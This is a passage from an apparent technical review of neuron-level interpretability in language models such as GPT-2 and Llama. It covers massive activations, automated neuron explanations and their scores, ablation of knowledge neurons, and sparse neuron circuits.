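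A few such tokens can dominate statistics about the whole model. Suppose that one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 in some direction and the other 99 have a value of zero. The variance in that direction is 9,900. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 300, that direction accounts for 97% of the total, even though 99 of every 100 tokens have the same value in it.

Delisle and Tan found figures close to this in real models. They calculated how much of the variance in the residual stream at the middle of each model lies along the single direction with the most variance. They also replaced each token's value in this direction with an average and measured the rise in prediction error. A rise of 0.80 means the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls to less than half its original value.

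| Model | Share of variance, all tokens | Share without first position | Rise in error, overall average | Rise in error, average for position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 5.87 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.01 | 0.00 |

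Nearly all of the effect comes from the first position in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, even though Llama has about 65 times as many parameters. Both models depend on a large value there, but the average value for that position works as well as the real one, so the value carries almost no information about the text.

Llama normally receives a special marker at the start of each text. When the researchers left it out, 91% of the variance still lay along one direction after they excluded the first position. So the huge values can occur at other positions, and excluding the first position reliably removes them only when the marker is present.

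The share of variance does not grow steadily with size within a family either. In a separate calculation, it was 93.4% in Pythia-160M, 96.4% in Pythia-1.4B and 95.7% in Pythia-6.9B. In Gemma-2, it fell from 78.1% in the 2-billion-parameter model to 70.0% in the 9-billion-parameter model. The share depends much more on depth. In Pythia-160M, the direction accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained versions of the model, it never exceeds about 5%, so the effect comes from training.

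Massive activations are also not a signal for word frequency, which models of every size represent in the rest of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan tried to predict the logarithm of the current token's frequency from the token's value in the dominant direction. That value explained at most 1.4% of the variation in any of the eight models they tested. The rest of the residual stream explained 91% to 94%, with no trend from GPT-2 small to the largest model, which has 9 billion parameters.

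### Opposite effects in GPT-2 and Llama

Delisle and Tan mainly study how massive activations distort sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce a model's internal vectors, so errors in the dominant direction are penalised heavily. It can represent that direction with one feature or with several that each point partly along it, and the usual training objective favours neither solution.

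The researchers trained several autoencoders per model, varying the random starting point and the order of the data. They ranked features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2 small, only 5.5% of the 50 most important features had a close match in another run, compared with 46.6% of all features, so most of the top features depended on the particular training run. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 39.5% and 66.2%. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the rate for the top 50 rose to 73% in GPT-2 and 94.5% in Llama.

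The same correction had opposite effects on how easy the features were to explain. One language model described each of the 100 most important features, and another used the description to predict which texts activated the feature. The score is the probability that an activating text ranks above a non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Describing model | Correction | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B | Difference |
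|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before | 0.470 | 0.835 | 0.365 |
| Qwen | After | 0.727 | 0.742 | 0.015 |
| Mistral | Before | 0.665 | 0.831 | 0.166 |
| Mistral | After | 0.715 | 0.733 | 0.018 |

Llama's most important features seem much easier to explain than GPT-2's before the correction, but the two models are almost equal after it. The initial gap probably arises because the features that rebuild the dominant direction in Llama activate almost exclusively on the start marker. "Activates at the start of the text" is an accurate and easy description of such a feature, but it reveals nothing about concepts. GPT-2's tokenizer does not add a marker by default, so the first token is usually an ordinary word that differs from text to text, which makes the corresponding features in GPT-2 harder to describe.

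Some of Llama's lead remains after the correction. For 100 randomly chosen features, it scores between 0.05 and 0.07 higher than GPT-2 both before and after. The comparison examines features instead of neurons and uses one autoencoder per model and condition, from one middle layer. Still, it shows that a few uninformative tokens can create most of an apparent difference between the two families.

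### What massive activations mean for reading neurons

Massive activations lie in residual dimensions, so a vocabulary projection of an MLP neuron's output weights does not include them. They therefore do not affect Lim and Lauw's results for MLP neurons on the direct path.

Their check on real text is more vulnerable to massive activations because it selects the residual dimensions with the highest activations. The texts in the M10 collection are very short and the threshold was only 1%, so a dimension that was among the most active only on first tokens could easily pass. But massive activations affect few dimensions, and the check selected 32% of the dimensions in GPT-2 small for this collection, so most of them must have qualified for other reasons.

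MLP blocks in the early layers write the huge values that appear in the residual stream. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the output of only the second MLP block in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction error rose from 2.6 to 10.9, almost as bad as picking tokens at random. In GPT-2 small, doing the same to either of the two blocks that contribute most to this direction made practically no difference. In Pythia, the damage was smaller in the largest model than in the smallest, so the difference between Llama and GPT-2 probably has more to do with model family than with size.

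Some early neurons in Llama may therefore be vital to the model without representing any concept. They would probably activate most strongly on start markers, so a list of their top texts would show only the beginnings of unrelated documents. Researchers can avoid this by excluding the marker's position when they collect activating texts, as long as the model still receives the marker.

The complete path raises a different concern because it sends a single vector through the later layers, as if the text had only one token. In real text, GPT-2 and Llama produce their huge values at the first token. If an artificial vector triggers these values too, the later layers might push the outputs of many neurons towards the same tokens. On this path, LLaMA-7B's positive pools do contain far more words than its negative pools, unlike on the direct path. But if most neurons ended up with the same topics,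 the words in those topics would appear in far more than 18% of pools, and the filter would have caught them. It removed only about 3% of LLaMA-7B's topics, so any common push from the later layers leaves most neurons with different topics.

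## Can the neurons of larger models be explained, and do the explanations hold up?

In 2023, GPT-4 could rarely find a short description that predicted the activations of a neuron in GPT-2 XL. A later method found much better descriptions for neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the two methods differ too much for their scores to show which model's neurons are easier to explain. In both the GPT-2 and Llama families, switching off a few well-chosen neurons can change the model's answer. But some of the neurons that matter most to an answer have no obvious meaning, and different sets of neurons can have nearly the same effect.

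### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe neurons from their activating texts, as human annotators did in earlier studies. They also tested each description. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives texts that strongly activate the neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
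2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is the explanation score.

Suppose the explanation is "words about drinks" and the text is "She drank tea on Tuesday". The simulator might predict 0, 3, 10, 0 and 0 for the five words. If the real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.95. If the neuron also responds to days of the week, and its activation on "Tuesday" is 8 as well, the correlation falls to 0.51. A polysemantic neuron therefore tends to get a low score unless the explanation covers all its concepts. An unrelated explanation should score around 0.

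The choice of texts affects the score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability* how the team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and based each explanation on the 20 that activated the neuron most. Many neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain too few activations for a reliable score. The team therefore also calculated scores on a mixture of random and strongly activating texts. These scores are higher but depend heavily on the neuron's strongest activations.

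A correlation does not reveal whether the explanation captures what matters to GPT-2's predictions. For that, the team designed an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs:

ablation score = 1 − (change in predictions with simulated activations) / (change in predictions with the neuron's average activation)

Each change is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If using the average activation changes the predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This test takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

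### Most GPT-2 neurons score poorly

OpenAI explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It reports that over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which later adapted the method for Llama, reports that the average score was only 0.151. The scores are correlations, so squaring them gives the share of the variation that the predictions can account for, which is 64% for a score of 0.8 and about 2% for a score of 0.151.

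A low score can mean that a neuron doesn't represent a simple concept, or that it does and GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones, and scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations. Some neurons can therefore be explained better than their scores indicate.

Another experiment suggests that explaining single neurons also contributes to the low scores. The team took a random combination of a layer's neurons, called a direction, and had GPT-4 explain it. They then adjusted the direction so that its activations fitted the explanation better, and repeated both steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The layer therefore seems to contain concepts that GPT-4 can describe but that no single neuron isolates. The comparison favours the directions, though,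 because the team adjusted them to fit their explanations but left the neurons unchanged.

Atkinson and Feucht also report that scores fall in later layers and drop sharply as the explained model gets larger. OpenAI suggests the two trends may be connected, because later layers are harder to explain. However, the decline with depth may not be steady. If it were, layer 10 of GPT-2 XL should average well above the model's overall 0.151, because it is only about a fifth of the way through the model. This comparison assumes both figures use the same kind of score.

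Larger models can have more explainable neurons even if their average scores are lower. The number of Rosetta neurons, for example, grows with model size even though their share falls. Training models with different activation functions also raised scores, so a difference in scores between GPT-2 and LLaMA might be due to their activation functions rather than their size.

### Even the best explanations miss many activations

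*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations for the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 itself rated as well explained, which would be about 1,800 neurons in GPT-2 XL. It treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron is active. The explanations had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so more than a third of the predicted activations did not occur, and the explanations missed half of the actual activations.

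An explanation can have a high score but low recall, because the score is a correlation that depends mostly on the neuron's strongest activations, while recall counts weak and strong activations equally.

The study also intervened on the neurons and found no evidence that they play a causal role in how GPT-2 uses the concepts in their explanations. This does not rule out a causal role, especially if other neurons carry the same information.

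### Describing every neuron in a Llama model

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, so the team described each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately. One neuron activated most negatively on texts about places on the US west coast, such as Portland and Puget Sound, and most positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

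The team generated 25 candidate descriptions for each side of each neuron and kept the one that scored highest on texts not used to write them. These were the 20 texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. Generating several candidates matters because scores for the same neuron can vary widely. In one example, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best one described word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the others, which mentioned technical terms, capital letters or stability, scored 0.28 or lower.

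Scoring millions of candidates with a large model would have been too slow, so the team trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to act as the simulator, using real activations as the correct answers. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

For comparison, a human expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons. The expert was one of the researchers, chosen because their descriptions scored consistently higher than those of three other people. The expert could check each description's score and revise it, and wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron. The table also includes scores from a second simulator, a larger Llama model that was given instructions similar to those in the GPT-2 study but no special training.

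| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Automatic description better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 neurons |
| Instructed Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 neurons |

The first simulator learned from automatic descriptions, which may give those descriptions an advantage, but they also scored slightly higher than the expert's with the second simulator. The model had 25 attempts per neuron and the expert had about three, so the higher scores don't show that the model understands neurons better. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a human reader.

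Across the model's 32 layers, average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose. In layers 14 to 18 and layers 30 and 31, the distribution of scores had two peaks, which suggests that these layers contain one group of neurons that the method describes well and another that it describes poorly. The pattern across layers was similar with two other explainer models. It differs from the decline Bills and colleagues found in GPT-2. Scores were lowest about a third of the way through the model, the same region where Gerstner and Schütze found that half of the neurons in a smaller Llama model write to a direction they also read. This may be a coincidence, but such neurons could be hard to describe from activating texts if their main role is to add related information.

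The Llama descriptions have a similar weakness to those for GPT-2 because they mainly cover the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found neurons described as biblical that were also active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They also found that neurons that strongly influenced a particular output were sometimes less active than in any of the texts used to produce their descriptions.

### Why 0.61 and 0.151 are not comparable

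It would be easy to conclude from these averages that neurons in Llama are four times as explainable as neurons in GPT-2. But the two studies measured different things:

| | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | GPT-4 with instructions | Llama trained for the task |
| Descriptions | One per neuron | Best of 25 for each side of a neuron |
| Source texts | 50,000 texts | Chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text |
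| Neurons in the average | All | 100 randomly chosen |
| Average score | 0.151 | 0.61 |

Switching from the trained to the instructed simulator lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same neurons and descriptions. This drop is half the gap between the two studies. The rest could come from choosing the best of 25 descriptions, splitting each neuron into two sides, or using the larger collection of texts, which offers more examples of rare concepts.

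Llama's neurons might still be easier to describe. When Choi and colleagues gave the explainer activations in the GPT-2 study's format, scores were lower than with their own format but still above 0.151. They list the explained model and the texts among the possible reasons for the gap. Running their procedure on GPT-2 XL, with the same simulator for both models, would show how much of the gap remains.

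Both averages are compatible with the weak topical signal that Lim and Lauw found in the words LLaMA's neurons promote, because explanation scores concern what activates a neuron. Some neurons, such as the one that responds to "ab", can also be described accurately without mentioning a topic.

### A comparison in which only the neurons change

GPT-2 and Llama differ in many ways. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training 35 small models that differ only in how many neurons they have and how many can be active at once. Each has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

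In the sparse models, each layer keeps its K highest activations at every token and sets the rest to zero. In the main sparse model, K is 8 and each layer has 8,192 neurons, so only about one neuron in 1,000 can be active at a given token. This limit, which dense models don't have, strongly favors neurons that each have a specific function.

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons in each model, based on the texts that activated each neuron most. GPT-4o-mini then had to decide, from the description alone, which of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an average accuracy of 0.5. These scores are classification accuracies, so they cannot be compared with the correlations above.

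| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, predicts as well as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, as wide as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

Limiting the number of active neurons raised the score from 0.667 to 0.866 at the same width. Guessing would score 0.5, so the margin above guessing more than doubled. However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model to predict text equally well.

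The dense models also seem to become somewhat easier to explain as they get wider, although the confidence intervals overlap or touch. Bills and colleagues, by contrast, found larger models harder to explain. One possible reason for the difference is that Korznikov and colleagues widened only the MLP blocks, whereas a larger language model usually also has more layers and a wider residual stream. Another is that children's stories involve relatively few concepts, so a wide model may come closer to having enough neurons for all of them.

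The team also trained a dense MLP block to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. Such concrete examples of superposition are rarely available in GPT-2 or LLaMA, where nobody knows in advance which features the neurons mix. The result also suggests that low explanation scores in dense models need not mean the concepts are missing, since the dense block has to reproduce what the interpretable sparse neurons did.

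The score of 0.866 does not predict results for GPT-2 or LLaMA, because neither limits the number of active neurons. But the experiment shows that changing how neurons become active can affect interpretability more than increasing their number 32-fold. The switch from GELU to gated neurons could therefore raise or lower interpretability more than model size does.

### Switching off ten neurons

The tests so far check whether a person or a model can describe a neuron. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* instead examines which neurons matter to an answer. It used 1,350 sentences about six kinds of knowledge for GPT-2 large and 3,141 for LLaMA-7B. For every sentence, the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

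The importance of an MLP neuron is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer when the neuron's contribution joins the residual stream:

importance = log p(answer | h + a × v) − log p(answer | h)

Here h is the residual stream just before the MLP block adds its output, and a × v is the neuron's contribution. The method computes the probabilities by applying the unembedding matrix without running the later layers. If a neuron doubles the answer's probability from 1% to 2%, its importance is log 2, or 0.69.

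For each sentence, the researchers set the weights of the ten most important neurons to zero and ran the model again. They repeated the test with ten neurons chosen in other ways. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer.

| How the ten neurons were chosen | GPT-2 large | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Largest increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
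| Largest increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Longest output weight vectors | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Largest activations, ignoring sign | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Switching off the ten most important neurons cut the answer's probability by 52% in GPT-2 large, which has about 184,000 neurons, and by 57% in LLaMA-7B, which has about 352,000. Strongly active neurons are not necessarily important to the answer. Switching off the neurons with the largest activations slightly raised its probability, perhaps because some of them promote competing answers.

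Switching off 100 MLP neurons and 200 attention neurons lowered the probability by about 99% in both models. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by only 0.14%. On this test, single neurons matter about as much in LLaMA as in GPT-2, so LLaMA's weak topical signal probably doesn't mean that its neurons lack specific effects.

Many of the important neurons also had a readable vocabulary projection. For example, one in layer 29 of GPT-2 large promotes country names such as "Chile", "Finland" and "Latvia". But the method selects neurons that promote the correct answer, so we would expect the tokens they promote to include the answer and similar words. The method also selects neurons separately for each sentence and requires the correct answer in advance. It therefore identifies which neurons contribute to one prediction, but doesn't show that a neuron stands for a concept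 across many texts.

To see how often the same neurons were important, the researchers also counted the MLP neurons that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences about each type of knowledge. On average, this number was 27.6% of 300 in GPT-2 and 14.1% in LLaMA. LLaMA may have more specialised neurons, such as separate ones for different groups of countries, or it may spread the same knowledge over more neurons. Some drop is unsurprising because LLaMA also has almost twice as many neurons.

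### Important neurons without a readable meaning

Earlier neurons activate the late neurons that promote an answer. The same study looked for these earlier neurons by calculating how well their contributions matched the input weights of important attention neurons. Switching off the top 1,000 for each sentence lowered the probability of the correct answer by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons.

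Most of these earlier neurons had no clear meaning in their vocabulary projections. One exception, in layer 7 of LLaMA-7B, promotes "Belgium", "Ireland" and "Vienna", but also "Kansas" and "wings". Vocabulary projection is least reliable in early layers, so the texts that activate these neurons might reveal more about their role. Still, keeping only neurons with a readable projection would discard most of a group that the model needs for its answer.

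### How few neurons does Llama need for a task?

Switching off important neurons shows that the model needs them. A stricter test is to keep a small set of neurons and neutralise all the others. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They call such a set of neurons and the connections between them a circuit.

The task was to match a verb to its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The measure of success, m, is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. The researchers neutralised a neuron by fixing its activation at its average over a dataset, then calculated two values:

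faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with all neurons − m with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that all MLP neurons are fixed at their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it can perform the task alone, and a completeness of 0, because the neurons outside it can't perform the task. Suppose m is 4 with all neurons, 0 with none, 3.8 with only the circuit and 0.2 without it. The circuit then has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

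To choose the neurons, the researchers compared pairs of sentences such as "The parents" and "The parent". They calculated each neuron's attribution by multiplying the difference in its activation by an estimate of how strongly m depends on that neuron. If the activation is 3 for one sentence and 1 for the other, and each unit adds 0.2 to m, the attribution is 0.4. The estimate comes from a simplified version of the model that treats the nonlinear parts as fixed for the current sentence, which allows all neurons to be ranked after a single backward pass. The final tests used the original model.

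They chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. Circuits of about 200 neurons, or around 0.04% of the model's total, had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of distinct neurons may be smaller, because the count treats a neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units.

The attention blocks still run and the fixed neurons still contribute their averages, so the number does not mean that 200 neurons can handle grammar by themselves. If the averages come from similar sentences, they can carry everything those sentences have in common, such as that a verb should come next. The circuit then only has to supply what varies, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

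Earlier circuit studies often concluded that neurons were a poor unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues think one reason is that those studies treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which are residual dimensions, as neurons. Using the hidden layer instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that nonlinear functions act on each hidden coordinate separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons, while nothing similar happens in the output.

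The connections between neurons are much less compact. Starting with the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Circuits can be far smaller when the model's neurons are clearer. In the Sparse Transformer, 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability of "eat" after a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something. One of them responds to hunger, and multiplying its activation by −5 sharply lowered the probabilities of "eat" and "ate" and raised those of unrelated verbs such as "spin". For 14 of 15 other prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach the same level. But each of these circuits explains one prediction of a small model, so clearer neurons probably account for only part of the difference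 from Llama's 200.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied how the Instruct version of the model answers 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer this, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and used the Transluce descriptions to interpret them. They then hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

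To test the descriptions, they multiplied the activations in one group of neurons at a time by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's most likely answer in ways that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer, even though its six neurons had relevant descriptions.

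One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across the dataset. It is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. A recognisable concept, a description written without knowledge of this task, and a measurable effect on the output are together stronger evidence than an explanation score or an attribution alone.

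The researchers also picked the 23 neurons, which are 9% of those with a high attribution, because their descriptions made sense. They chose the layer 23 neuron because it had the highest attribution in its group. The results therefore show that some neurons in Llama have descriptions that hold up when researchers change the neurons' activations, but not how many do.

### Different selections can work equally well

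More than one set of neurons may pass these tests. In LLaMA-7B, switching off the ten neurons with the largest effect on log probability did only slightly more damage than switching off the ten with the largest effect on probability. But the neurons selected by log probability came from layers 17 to 31, while those selected by probability came only from layers 23 to 31. A researcher who selected neurons by probability could therefore have almost equally good evidence for concluding that the relevant knowledge is confined to the last quarter of the model.

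This can happen whenever an answer depends on several steps. If the model needs one group of neurons to link Dallas to Texas and another to link Texas to Austin, disabling either group can make the answer wrong. Two studies could then report entirely different neurons and measure the same drop in the correct answer's probability.

Testing both faithfulness and completeness narrows down which neurons could make up the circuit. A circuit that contains only the second step should fail the faithfulness test, because it never receives the result of the first. A completeness near zero also rules out an independent backup that can do the whole task. But a slightly different set of neurons could get the same scores, for example if some neurons were replaced with others that do nearly the same job.

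Arora and colleagues found that, with their attribution method, circuits made of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, so either can serve as the unit of analysis. Neurons have a practical advantage because autoencoder circuits require training an extra network and leave part of the model's activity unexplained. But two accurate accounts of the same behaviour can divide it into different parts, so a faithful circuit does not prove that its neurons are the units in which Llama represents concepts.
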